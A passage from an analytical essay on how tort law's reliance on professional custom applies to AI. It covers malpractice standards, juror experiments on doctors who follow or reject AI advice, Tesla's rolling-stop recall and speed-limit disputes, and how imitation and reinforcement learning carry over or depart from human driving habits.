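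Other counts give very different results. Stewart and Peck (2025), in *A Bridge Too Far*, find a reasonable-provider standard in the model jury instructions of every American jurisdiction. Satz and Vertinsky (2025), in *Customary Corruption*, examine cases and statutes and conclude that custom still plays a critical role in most states, and often a decisive one. The same state can appear on both sides. Peters listed Wisconsin among the states that had abandoned custom, based on a 1996 decision, but his 2024 article quotes a 2017 Wisconsin opinion under which customary care "need not be scientifically tested or proven effective". Judges may also apply a different standard from the one they state. Peters notes that even in states that officially follow custom, trial courts often let experts testify that care was unacceptable without asking what most doctors do.

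One argument for the retreat is that medical customs can be poor. Peters's worst example is the radical mastectomy, a disfiguring operation. Cancer surgeons were so confident in it that they held up clinical trials for decades. He also cites evidence that doctors who own a laboratory or X-ray facility order such tests far more often than other doctors, which weakens the belief that doctors always put patients first.

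To address the fear of incompetent juries, Peters relies on studies that compare verdicts with the views of independent medical reviewers. Patients won only about half of the trials that the reviewers thought they should win. They also won 10 to 20% of the cases that reviewers rated as weak, but reviewers typically disagree with one another in 25 to 30% of such cases. These figures suggest that jurors favour doctors when in doubt. They are weaker evidence of how jurors behave when free to reject custom, because many of those juries were probably instructed to follow it.

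In 2024 the American Law Institute approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. Under Section 5, a doctor must provide care of a kind "regarded as competent" by comparable providers working in comparable conditions. Doctors' opinion of a practice therefore matters more than how many of them follow it. According to Peters, an early draft made custom the presumptive standard, but the drafters removed this language because lawyers who represent patients objected strongly. The draft that went to the members still described prevailing practice as usually competent. But if doctors themselves consider a common practice less than competent, a doctor cannot defend it by showing that many others follow it.

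The restatement returns only part of the decision to the jury. Hall (2026), in *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively*, stresses that the profession's view of competence still binds jurors, unlike the views of tug owners. A patient can attack an obsolete custom, but needs expert testimony that competent doctors reject it. Helling would probably have lost under this standard too, because the experts on both sides agreed that her doctors had met the standards of their specialty.

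### Two schools of thought

A strict custom rule can punish doctors for being ahead of their colleagues. Periop Leader (2025), a trade publication, describes a doctor who followed evidence-based guidelines and did not order a blood test for prostate cancer. Another doctor later found advanced cancer. The patient sued and won, partly because evidence-based care was presented at trial as inferior to the common practice of testing.

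Courts protect some doctors in this position through the "two schools of thought" rule. Danzon's *Liability for Medical Malpractice* (1991) includes the rule in its definition of due care, which covers the customary practice of doctors in good standing "or a significant minority of such physicians". A doctor who shows that a respectable minority uses the same treatment has met the standard, even if jurors find the majority's reasons more convincing. In *Jones v. Chidester* (1992), Pennsylvania's highest court required support from a "considerable number" of recognised and respected professionals. *Bolam* protects English doctors in a similar way through its "responsible body" test.

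The 2024 restatement extends this idea to written guidelines. Under Section 6(b), evidence that a doctor followed a relevant and authoritative guideline can be enough for a jury to find that the doctor met an acceptable alternative standard. Hall gives the example of a doctor who tells a low-risk patient that she needs a mammogram only every two years, as the Preventive Services Task Force recommends. If cancer appears after 20 months, the doctor can rely on that guideline, even though the American Cancer Society recommends yearly screening. Departing from the Society's advice does not by itself prove negligence.

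Stewart and Peck call this one-sided and warn that professional bodies with conflicts of interest could write guidelines to protect their members. Hall replies that patients can still challenge a guideline with expert evidence. He defends the asymmetry by arguing that several approaches are often acceptable, so departing from one proves little.

The two-schools rule protects doctors who follow a minority practice, but not the first doctor to use a new method. In Parchomovsky and Stein's example, an inventor's new method injures fewer patients than the customary one, but the inventor has no school to cite until other doctors adopt it. A robot that finds a new technique by trial and error would be in the same position, however good its results in simulation.

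### Who could claim deference for a machine

A company sued over a robot might claim professional deference in two ways. It could argue that its engineers are professionals who followed the accepted practice of their field, or that the robot did what accepted practice would have allowed a surgeon to do.

The argument about engineers draws most on the work of the legal scholar Bryan Choi. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) proposes that courts should treat an occupation as a profession when its work depends on subjective judgement, that judgement carries a high risk of bad outcomes, and society cannot do without the service. He had earlier concluded that software developers qualify, but he doubts that AI developers do. AI developers exercise judgement mainly before training, when they choose the learning method, its settings and the data. But their techniques are fairly uniform, so experts may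 come to agree on what good work requires. Choi also did not consider AI services essential in 2024. He therefore favoured strict liability for the time being. Later, courts could apply the professional standard to matters on which experts still disagree and ordinary reasonable care to the rest.

Choi's shorter essay from the same year is more sympathetic to deference. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi 2024) argues that a customary standard may suit AI better than a single test of reasonableness, because practices change quickly and differ between applications. It would also give competing approaches room to develop. Developers would have to explain their customs in court and would remain liable for obviously unacceptable practices. A firm that trains cars to imitate drivers and a firm that uses reinforcement learning could each claim to belong to a respectable school of thought,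 and a jury could not then hold the choice of method alone against either.

This would protect a new training method before the industry had agreed on it, but the reasons for trusting doctors apply poorly to robot makers. Arizona's court refused to extend that trust to automotive engineers because it expected doctors to care less about profit. Satz and Vertinsky argue that even in medicine, drug companies shape prescribing customs to expand their markets. An engineer's employer sells the product whose safety is in dispute, and many of the people at risk, such as cyclists, never chose to deal with that company. The custom would also be hard to prove. Peters points out that medical experts often cannot say what fraction of doctors would have acted as the defendant did, and robot makers have commercial reasons to keep their training methods secret.

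The case for deferring to custom is better when a machine does a professional's job. Jurors are no better at judging a robot's incision than a surgeon's, and it would be odd if a hospital were liable for an accepted technique only when a robot performed it. Choi cites scholars who would judge an AI system's actions as if a person had performed them.

But professional customs are adapted to human professionals. Suppose a machine could measure eye pressure at every visit for a few cents and sort out most of the false alarms itself. The burden of testing in the glaucoma example would fall sharply, and the custom of not testing patients under 40 would no longer show that skipping the test was reasonable. A machine trained on the work of many surgeons might also start an operation with one school's method and finish it with another's, a combination that neither school accepts. And if thousands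 of hospitals used the same machine, a minority technique could become the usual one without most surgeons being persuaded.

Driverless cars have the weakest claim to custom as a defence, because courts have never deferred to drivers' customs as they have to doctors'. As Choi notes, the law holds a professional racing driver and a newly licensed teenager to the same standard on the road. The maker of a car that drifts around a truck therefore could not defend the manoeuvre by arguing that a respectable minority of drivers, namely rally drivers, would do the same.

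## Unusual treatment on a machine's advice: does departing from custom add liability?

Many medical AI systems only give advice, and a doctor decides whether to act on it. When the advice is unusual, the doctor must either ignore it or depart from professional custom. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) examines how American malpractice law would treat each choice. In its example, a woman has ovarian cancer, and her hospital routinely uses an AI tool to help set the dose of a chemotherapy drug.

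The tool may recommend the standard dose or a non-standard one, its advice may be right or wrong for this patient, and the doctor may accept or reject it, which makes eight combinations. In four of them the patient gets the right dose and has no injury to sue over. In the other four she is harmed, and liability depends on whether she received the standard dose. A doctor who gave the standard dose will usually escape liability, even after rejecting correct advice to give a different one, while a doctor who gave a non-standard dose will probably be liable, even if the tool recommended it.

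Price and colleagues concluded that the safest way for doctors to use medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool to support existing decision-making processes" (quoted in AuntMinnie's radiology news article *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*). But a tool that is better than the doctor will sometimes disagree with them, and a doctor who uses it only for confirmation will ignore it when it does. The two-schools rule helps only if a respectable minority of doctors already gives the unusual dose, but a tool that tailors doses to individual patients may recommend one that no group of doctors uses.

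This analysis describes legal doctrine. Jurors who hear such a case may not share the law's preference for custom.

### How people judged the doctor

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the four harmful combinations in an experiment. In March 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults, matched to the population by age, race and sex. Each participant read one version of the cancer case, in which an approved tool recommended either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or 4,500 mg, the doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher rating implies a lower risk of liability. About a third failed comprehension checks, which left 1,356 responses, but the results held when the researchers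 included everyone.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults. They also recruited 248 doctors from four German university hospitals, because German courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinions often decide malpractice cases. The mean ratings were:

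| Tool's advice | Doctor's choice | Dose given | Liable under legal doctrine? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accepts | Standard | Probably not | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejects | Non-standard | Probably | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard | Accepts | Non-standard | Probably | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
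| Non-standard | Rejects | Standard | Probably not | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

Jurors considered both whether a doctor followed custom and whether the doctor followed the machine's advice. In 2020, reasonableness ratings averaged 5.16 for the two doctors who gave the standard dose and 4.48 for the two who gave the higher dose, so departing from custom lowered a doctor's rating by about 0.7 of a point. Rejecting the machine's advice lowered it by 1.2 points. Jurors even rated the doctor who gave five times the usual dose on the machine's advice slightly more reasonable than the doctor who refused to, although the doctor who refused has the stronger position under legal doctrine.

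Tobia and colleagues concluded that people take both custom and the machine's advice into account. They considered whether the averages might combine two camps, one judging by custom and the other by the machine's advice, but the ratings in each group had a single peak. They also asked participants whether most doctors would have made the same decision, and the answers followed the same pattern. So a machine's advice may change what people believe is customary, even when they know the dose is non-standard.

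The 2023 results in the United States showed the same pattern with much smaller differences. Departing from custom now lowered a doctor's rating by about 0.3 of a point, and rejecting the advice lowered it by about 0.4. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. These figures suggest that it shrank, though differences between the two samples could explain part of the change. German adults gave custom somewhat more weight than the machine's advice. German doctors were the most lenient group. They rated the two doctors who accepted the advice almost equally and showed no clear penalty for departing from custom, although a sample of 248 could easily miss a small one.

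These ratings are an imperfect guide to verdicts. Participants heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate. In a real trial, an expert for the patient would explain what a fivefold dose does to the body. If a doctor clearly followed accepted practice, a judge might end the case before a jury heard it. Nobody knows how many verdicts would change with a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale.

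The design also makes it hard to tell why people disapproved of rejecting the advice. Since every patient was harmed, the advice was right whenever the doctor rejected it. Participants may have been punishing the doctor for ignoring a good warning, and might have done the same if the warning had come from a colleague. Neither experiment included a human adviser or a doctor with no AI tool, so the experiments can't show whether using AI raises or lowers a doctor's liability overall.

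### Radiologists who missed what the machine found

Research on radiologists fills part of this gap. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, half did when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it.

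The radiologist made the same mistake each time, so the machine's result had itself become a standard of comparison. In the version where both had missed the bleeding, telling some participants the AI's false omission rate (the share of scans it calls normal that are in fact abnormal) also reduced support for the patient, from half to one-third. Bernstein suggests that people often assume AI is perfect until they learn otherwise.

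A follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied the radiologist's procedure instead. All 282 participants read that the AI had correctly flagged the brain scan and that the radiologist had disagreed. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. The share fell to 52.9% when the radiologist had read the scan first without the AI and then again with it, even though that radiologist had missed the bleeding twice. Participants may have given credit for independent judgement or inferred that the bleeding was hard to see.

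These studies measure the penalty for disagreeing with a machine, not for departing from custom. A doctor who receives unusual advice risks the first penalty by rejecting it and the second by following it, and which is larger may change with public opinion. In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Bernstein says perceptions of AI and of human liability are "evolving quickly along with the technology". *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, who reports that the body handling negligence claims for England's National Health Service has received its first claims in which AI use may have played a part.

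### The tax on innovators

The experiments concern a doctor's decision about one patient. Parchomovsky and Stein focus more on the people who invent new treatments and products. Their argument starts from the premise that negligence, product liability and malpractice law all place an extra burden on defendants who depart from custom.

They add that rules of evidence make this burden heavier. One is *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", which lets a jury infer negligence from an unusual accident when the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused it. A defendant who took the conventional precautions can often avoid this inference, but one who relied on a new precaution may not be able to. Another is the *Frye* rule, which many state courts apply to exclude expert evidence outside the scientific consensus. An inventor may therefore be unable to call the one expert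 who could explain why the new method is safer.

Their last premise is that innovators foresee all this and change their plans. Some will drop an idea. Others will patent an invention but never sell it, because liability begins only when people use the product. And some will make small improvements to conventional technology, where custom still offers some protection.

Suppose two firms each make a surgical device. The figures here are invented to show how large the effect could be. Surgeons use each firm's device on 10,000 patients, and each device injures 100 of them. Every injured patient sues for $200,000. Patients win 20% of their cases against Firm A, which uses the customary design, and 70% against Firm B, which uses a new one.

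| | Firm A: customary design | Firm B: new design |
|---|---|---|
| Patients injured | 100 | 100 |
| Share of claims won by patients | 20% | 70% |
| Total damages | $4 million | $14 million |
| Damages per patient treated | $400 | $1,400 |

The devices are equally dangerous, but Firm B pays $1,000 more for each patient treated. This is what Parchomovsky and Stein mean by a tax on innovators. Most of Firm A's injured patients bear their own losses, which is the subsidy to imitators. Firm B would have to cut its injuries from 100 to 28 before its damages fell below Firm A's.

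The example depends on the gap between 20% and 70%, and the real gap is unknown. The decisions that followed *The T.J. Hooper* should narrow it, because a firm that follows custom can still lose. The American move away from judging doctors by medical custom should narrow it for them too. In the dosage experiments, people judged doctors only modestly more harshly for departing from custom, and a recommendation from an approved machine could offset this.

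The first of two possible reforms that Parchomovsky and Stein propose, "equalizing down", would remove custom's privileged status and have courts compare costs and benefits directly. They concede that custom makes facts easier to establish, protects defendants from jurors' whims and makes verdicts more predictable. But they argue that these benefits can never exceed the total value of all tort suits, whereas the value of innovation is virtually limitless. This comparison is not quite fair, because it counts the value of all innovation rather than only the innovations that custom rules prevent. Parchomovsky and Stein accept that many innovations appear under the present rules.

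The second reform, "equalizing up", would keep the custom rules and let boards of industry experts give selected innovations the same status as custom. Bexis (2008), writing on a blog about drug and medical device law, welcomes the encouragement to innovate but distrusts using tort law to bring about social change. Bexis also objects to the first reform, because due care is supposed to be backward-looking and because a firm should have a defence when the government dictated the custom. A board could help an inventor with no school of thought to cite, since it could approve a method before other doctors adopted it. The board would need good evidence from trials or simulations, though, and its members might work for firms that sell the conventional product.

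### Is tort law hostile to new technology?

Henderson argues in *Tort vs. Technology* that American tort law accommodates innovation. Outside product liability, it shields new technology from strict liability and bars courts from judging care with hindsight. In product liability, courts generally reject claims that a whole category of product is defective, so someone injured on a trampoline generally cannot win by arguing that nobody should sell trampolines. Henderson thinks this rule is especially valuable for disruptive innovation, which replaces an established technology instead of improving it. Parchomovsky and Stein, by contrast, expect liability to push inventors away from breakthroughs and toward small improvements.

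Henderson disputes the premise that tort law as a whole heavily burdens innovators. Even if he is right, an innovator could still pay more than an imitator for the same injury, as Firm B does. His argument also rests on a reading of legal rules, and he calls his assessment empirically nonrigorous.

The protections he describes would not much help the maker of the drifting car from the opening example. They mainly cover risks that were hidden when the firm acted, and a firm that has simulated thousands of drifts will struggle to claim it could not have known of the danger. The rule about categories would not help much either, because the injured cyclist would claim only that this car should not have drifted, not that all driverless cars are defective.

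Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, attack a different premise, that more liability means less innovation. In their model, a firm earns *b* from a technology that injures someone with probability *r*, and each injury costs the firm *H* in expected liability. Its profit is therefore *b* − *rH*. The firm chooses how much effort, *x*, to put into replacing its old technology (o) with a new one (n). The effort succeeds with probability *x* and costs *x*²/2, so the firm's best choice is

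*x* = (*b*ₙ − *b*ₒ) + (*r*ₒ − *r*ₙ)*H*

If the new technology is safer, *r*ₒ is larger than *r*ₙ, and a rise in *H* increases the firm's effort. Liability discourages only technologies that are riskier than the ones they would replace.

But the model assumes that an injury costs the same amount, *H*, with both technologies, which Parchomovsky and Stein deny. If the costs differ, the last term becomes *r*ₒ*H*ₒ − *r*ₙ*H*ₙ. In their example of a doctor's invention, the customary method injures 5% of patients and the new one 2%. Liability then discourages the new method only if each injury costs the doctor more than 2.5 times as much as an injury from the customary method. With the hypothetical figures for the two firms, the ratio is 3.5, so liability would discourage the new method even though it is much safer. At a ratio of 2, liability would encourage it. The disagreement is therefore partly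 about this ratio, which nobody has measured.

The best evidence that liability can encourage innovation comes from medical devices. In earlier work, Galasso and Luo examined American states that capped damages for non-economic losses between 1985 and 2005. Medical device patenting fell by 15% on average after a state introduced a cap, whereas it should have risen if liability generally held innovation back. It fell most in the fields where patients were most likely to sue, probably because doctors who faced less liability wanted fewer devices that would help them avoid or manage risks. The number of highest-quality patents did not decline.

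Galasso and Luo also found a case where liability did suppress innovation. Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the raw material. DuPont won every case, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million, while its revenue from these implants had been only a few thousand dollars. Other suppliers left the market. In the five years after the bankruptcy, new patents for implants fell substantially compared with patents for other medical technologies. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing, making, testing or distributing the implants.

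These findings undermine the simple claim that liability discourages innovation, but they do not directly test the effect of added liability for departing from custom. Damage caps reduce liability for both customary and new treatments. DuPont was exposed to the lawsuits because it was rich and plaintiffs could sue it, and it would have been just as exposed if its material had been entirely conventional. Patent counts may also miss part of the effect that Parchomovsky and Stein predict, because they expect some inventors to obtain a patent and go no further.

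### When no human decides

For human doctors, legal doctrine clearly penalises departures from custom, but potential jurors penalise them only modestly in their ratings. The much larger gap that would make the safer method unprofitable remains an assumption. Even the modest penalty is hard to apply to a machine that acts alone, because a person made the final decision in all of these experiments.

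A doctor who gives an unusual dose on a tool's advice can cite that advice. When a surgical robot chooses and carries out an unusual technique, its maker has no such advice to cite, because the patient is complaining about the machine's own decision. The closest human equivalent may be the doctor who gave the higher dose although the tool had recommended the standard one. That doctor received the lowest rating in all four samples. But the doctor had also ignored a warning, which the robot may not have received, so the comparison probably exaggerates the penalty.

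The AI's error rate helped the radiologist by giving jurors a reason to doubt the machine, but the same figure would count against the maker of a robot that acted alone, unless the maker could show that human surgeons make the same error more often. The follow-up study suggests that an independent check could also reduce blame. A maker could ask a separate team to test an unusual technique before release, though jurors may be less impressed by a check that the maker paid for than by a radiologist's own first reading.

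Jurors' trust in medical machines may not extend to autonomous cars. Few jurors know what dose of a chemotherapy drug is safe, so they mostly have to rely on someone else's judgement, and the experiments suggest that they will accept a machine's. But most American jurors drive, so they will have their own opinion about whether a car should have drifted around a truck, and they may treat an unusual manoeuvre as a sign of carelessness.

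The maker would also share liability with fewer people. Galasso and Luo would keep users partly liable while machines still need supervision, so that surgeons train properly and prepare for malfunctions. A passenger in a driverless taxi has nothing to supervise, so a claim about an unusual manoeuvre would probably be against the companies that built and operated the car.

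## Rolling stops: a car that copied a common human habit

Jurors who drive may forgive a machine for doing what they do themselves. Many people slow to walking pace at a stop sign, see nobody coming and carry on, although the law requires a full stop. Some Tesla cars did the same from October 2020 until the company removed the feature through a recall in early 2022.

### The 2022 recall

The cars were running a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver supervises. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, describes a function called "rolling stop". It let a car pass through an all-way stop, where every approach has a stop sign, at up to 5.6 mph.

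The function worked only when seven conditions were met. It had to be switched on in the car's settings, and the car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph. The car also had to have a sufficient view and detect no relevant moving cars, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists, near the junction. Every road entering the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop.

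Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the function and decided the day after the second meeting to recall 53,822 vehicles. Tesla disabled the function with a software update, so owners did not have to visit a garage. The filing calls the decision voluntary, but the news site Electrek says NHTSA forced it.

Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from rolling stops, and its seven conditions were probably stricter than those many drivers follow. But a recall does not require an injury. The filing lists a possible increase in collisions as the safety risk, and it classifies the function as a defect even though it worked exactly as Tesla had designed it.

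A second recall, in February 2023, covered all 362,758 vehicles with the test software. Fortune (2023) reports that incomplete stops were again among the problems, along with driving straight on from turn-only lanes and not always following speed limits.

### Red lights and "Mad Max"

In October 2025 NHTSA opened a wider investigation into traffic violations by cars using FSD. The opening document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), covers about 2.88 million vehicles and 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. In other incidents, cars moved into oncoming lanes or ignored lane markings. By December the agency had 80 reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

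A fault in how the software read the signals is a more likely explanation for most of these violations than a copied habit. Some cars stopped completely at a red light and then drove through it, which few people do, and several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA is asking whether the software recognises signals and markings correctly, and whether its mistakes come too suddenly for a supervising driver to prevent.

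In January 2026 Tesla told NHTSA that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, at about 300 a day. Electrek's *Tesla is having a hard time turning over its FSD traffic violation* (2026) reports that NHTSA twice extended the deadline for Tesla's answer, to 9 March 2026 for the crash data.

Also in October 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla about a driving style called "Mad Max". Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* notes that Tesla had advertised it as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than its "Hurry" setting. Electrek reported that within a day of its release, people had seen cars in this mode rolling through stop signs and exceeding the speed limit by more than 15 mph. These early sightings don't establish how often the cars did so. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) quotes NHTSA as saying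 that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws.

### How a system absorbs a habit

Engineers deliberately wrote the 2020 rolling stop into the software, with a switch and a maximum speed. A car can also learn the habit from recordings of human drivers, without anyone deciding that it should. In *Article 39*, its submission for European approval, Tesla now describes a neural network at the core of FSD that learns to "imitate high quality and safe driving from humans".

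In a simple version of imitation learning, training makes this total error as small as possible:

Σ *w*ᵢ (*f*(*s*ᵢ) − *a*ᵢ)²

where *s*ᵢ is a recorded situation, *a*ᵢ is what the driver did, *f*(*s*ᵢ) is what the system would do, and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that example, normally 1. The formula contains no term for the law or for safety.

Suppose developers record 100 drivers at similar empty junctions, and 90 roll through at 4 mph while ten stop. A system that always stopped would have a total squared error of 90 × 4² = 1,440. Rolling through at the average speed of 3.6 mph would reduce the total to 144, the lowest possible. Training therefore moves the system away from the lawful stop because most drivers rolled through.

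Many systems instead learn how likely each action is. Such a system would learn that drivers roll 90% of the time. If it always chose the more likely action, it would roll at every empty junction and break the law more often than the people it learned from.

Developers can counter this by changing the examples or their weights. In the second kind of system, stopping becomes the more likely action once each full stop counts more than nine times as much as each roll. In the averaging system, a weight of nine only slows the roll to 2 mph. To get a true stop, the developers would have to delete the rolling examples, which would leave them with a tenth of the data.

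If most drivers who stopped in the remaining examples did so because another car was crossing, the system may learn to stop for cars rather than for signs, and still roll through empty junctions. Developers would also need recordings of full stops at empty junctions, and might have to instruct drivers to make those stops. They could also add a fixed rule that overrides the network at stop signs, or penalise rolling during reinforcement learning, which can produce behaviour that the human examples don't show.

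Tesla's phrase "high quality and safe driving" suggests that it selects its examples, but selecting for safety may not remove unlawful habits. A driver who rolls slowly through an empty junction brakes gently and hits nobody. Several of the safety measures in Tesla's submission, such as emergency braking, harsh acceleration and sharp cornering, would not detect a rolling stop. Tesla also reports more than 230,000 tests at features such as traffic lights and crosswalks in six European cities, with a pass rate above 99%. Tests like these could reveal whether the system has learned such a habit, if a slow roll counts as a failure.

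Whether a car's maker programmed a habit or the system learned it from data affects the evidence in a lawsuit more than the outcome. A written function with a speed setting proves that the maker chose the behaviour. A maker whose system learned the habit can say that nobody chose it, but negligence does not require intent. The maker selected the data and could have found the habit by testing the car at a few hundred stop signs. After the 2022 recall, a maker would also find it hard to claim that it could not have foreseen the problem.

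### Breaking a statute

In most American courts, breaking a safety statute without an excuse is negligence in itself, or at least creates a presumption of negligence, as in California. The leading New York case is *Martin v Herzog* (1920), in which a man died while driving a buggy without the lights that a statute required. Judge Cardozo held that omitting the lights without an excuse was negligence in itself, not just evidence of negligence for the jury to weigh.

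The violation must still have caused the harm. In *Larue v. Tiernan* (1940), a driver had parked on the wrong side of the highway. New York's Appellate Division said this would not be negligence unless it was causally connected to the injury, and found that connection.

This rule leaves little room for custom. Once a legislature has prescribed a safeguard, the standard of care is "what the Legislature has commanded" rather than what a prudent person would do, as Lehman (1939) wrote for New York's highest court in *Tedla v. Ellman*. A tug owner could cite the practice of other tug owners because no statute required radios, but a driver who rolls through a stop sign can't defend it by proving that most drivers do the same.

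When a person is supervising the car, the driver is legally responsible for the traffic violation. An injured person who sues the maker would have to argue that a design that breaks the law is defective, or that the maker was negligent in releasing it.

### When obeying is more dangerous

*Tedla v. Ellman* itself excused a violation. On a dark Sunday evening in December, Anna Tedla and her brother John Bachek were walking east along Sunrise Highway in New York, wheeling baby carriages full of junk they had collected to sell. The highway had no footpath, and soft grass separated its two roadways. A car hit them from behind, injuring Tedla and killing Bachek. The jury found the driver's negligence was the only cause.

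The defendants argued on appeal that the two pedestrians had also been negligent, which at that time would have barred their claims completely. A 1933 statute required people walking on a road to keep to the left of the centre line so that they would face oncoming traffic. Tedla and Bachek had kept to the right. But a policeman testified that very few cars were going east, while traffic in the other direction was very heavy. To obey the statute, they would have had to walk beside the heavy traffic.

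Lehman distinguished statutes that require an extra safeguard, such as lights on a buggy, from general rules of the road, which tell people how to proceed in usual conditions. Obeying the first kind cannot add to the danger. He thought it unreasonable to suppose the legislature wanted pedestrians to follow a rule of the road when doing so would put them in greater danger. A person who breaks the rule without good reason is still at fault. Two of the seven judges dissented, relying on *Martin v. Herzog*.

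Before 1933, pedestrians had probably kept to the right, as vehicles did, so Tedla and Bachek were following an old custom. Lehman excused them because the customary side was safer that evening, not because of the custom itself.

The exception also applies to drivers. Lehman quoted a comment in the first Restatement of Torts that says a law requiring people to drive on the right may allow them to cross to the other side if this is likely to prevent an accident. The exception would help the maker of a car that crosses the centre line to avoid a truck, if the maker could show that crossing was less dangerous than braking.

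The best excuse for a rolling stop is that a full stop may endanger a driver behind who does not expect it, but this does not apply to Tesla's function. The function worked only when the car detected no relevant traffic near the junction, and in that situation stopping endangers nobody. If a car rolled under those conditions and hit a cyclist, its sensors had probably missed the cyclist, and a full stop might have given it time to notice them.

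### Speeding to match traffic

Exceeding the speed limit to keep up with other cars is a harder case, because a slow car can be a hazard. In its European submission, Tesla asks to let FSD exceed the detected limit when that suits the surrounding traffic. Tesla examined 708 randomly chosen European driving samples in which FSD was over the limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, FSD drove no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it.

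This is evidence of custom. To use Lehman's exception, Tesla would need evidence that driving at the speed limit would have been more dangerous at that moment, for example because cars behind were braking hard, and would have to explain why the car could not have moved to a slower lane. Tedla and Bachek had no such option because the grass was too soft to walk on. They also mainly endangered themselves, whereas a speeding car endangers other people. A short burst of speed to escape a merging truck would fit the exception much better than driving a whole journey at the speed of the traffic.

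European regulators have argued about how much speeding to allow. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD in April 2026 with a setting that let drivers choose a speed up to 50% above the limit. Machnig (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD* that a Belgian study found the system recognised 30 km/h zones but often drove through them at 44 km/h. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, argued in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) that the EU should reject the setting. Sweden opposed EU-wide approval unless Tesla stopped its cars from exceeding posted limits, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*.

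Germany accepted a speed margin of 10% on the grounds that slightly exceeding the limit can sometimes smooth the flow of traffic (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*). In November, RDW approved a cut to 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The margin will also return to zero each time the car starts (IT之家, 2026, *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整*), so a driver who wants to speed must choose to do so on every trip. EU member states may vote on the system on 15 December 2026 (ETSC, 2026, *Q&A*).

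The cut makes a large difference to safety, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car travelling 50% over the limit needs 2.25 times the braking distance of a car at the limit, and a car 10% over needs 1.21 times. But Germany allows even 10% to keep traffic smooth, and Lehman excused Tedla for avoiding danger, not for convenience. Under his reasoning, a driver who hit someone at 33 km/h in a 30 km/h zone would still need a better excuse than the flow of traffic, although the claimant would have to prove that the extra 3 km/h contributed to the harm.

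In the United States, a petition before NHTSA alleges that Tesla's robotaxis, which have no driver to take responsibility for their speed, exceed the limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents, with no crashes. The evidence is thin, since the petitioner supplied only three videos. If the allegation is true, matching other traffic would be a poor excuse, because school-zone limits exist to protect children from drivers who go too fast. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate, according to *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026).

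## Driving learned by trial and error: how optimization leaves human practice

Reinforcement learning can remove unlawful habits that a car copied from human drivers, but it can also produce manoeuvres that almost no driver would attempt. Developers therefore often reward the car for good outcomes and penalize it for departing from human behaviour. The size of the penalty, which they choose, largely determines how far the finished car's driving differs from what people do.

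### A penalty for departing from human behaviour

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in a situation. The human reference policy gives these probabilities for people, estimated from recordings. Training then searches for the policy *π* that makes this quantity as large as possible:

expected reward − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ human)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

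KL(*π* ‖ human) = Σ *π*(*a*) ln [*π*(*a*) / human(*a*)]

The sum runs over all the actions *a*. It is zero if the car acts exactly as people do, and large if the car often does something that people seldom do. The number *β* is the price of departing from human behaviour. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, give the well-known solution:

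*π*(*a*) ∝ human(*a*) × exp(reward(*a*) / *β*)

The formula multiplies each human probability by its exponential factor, then divides by the total so that the new probabilities add up to 1. When an action has later consequences, "reward" means how much better than average the expected outcome of the action is.

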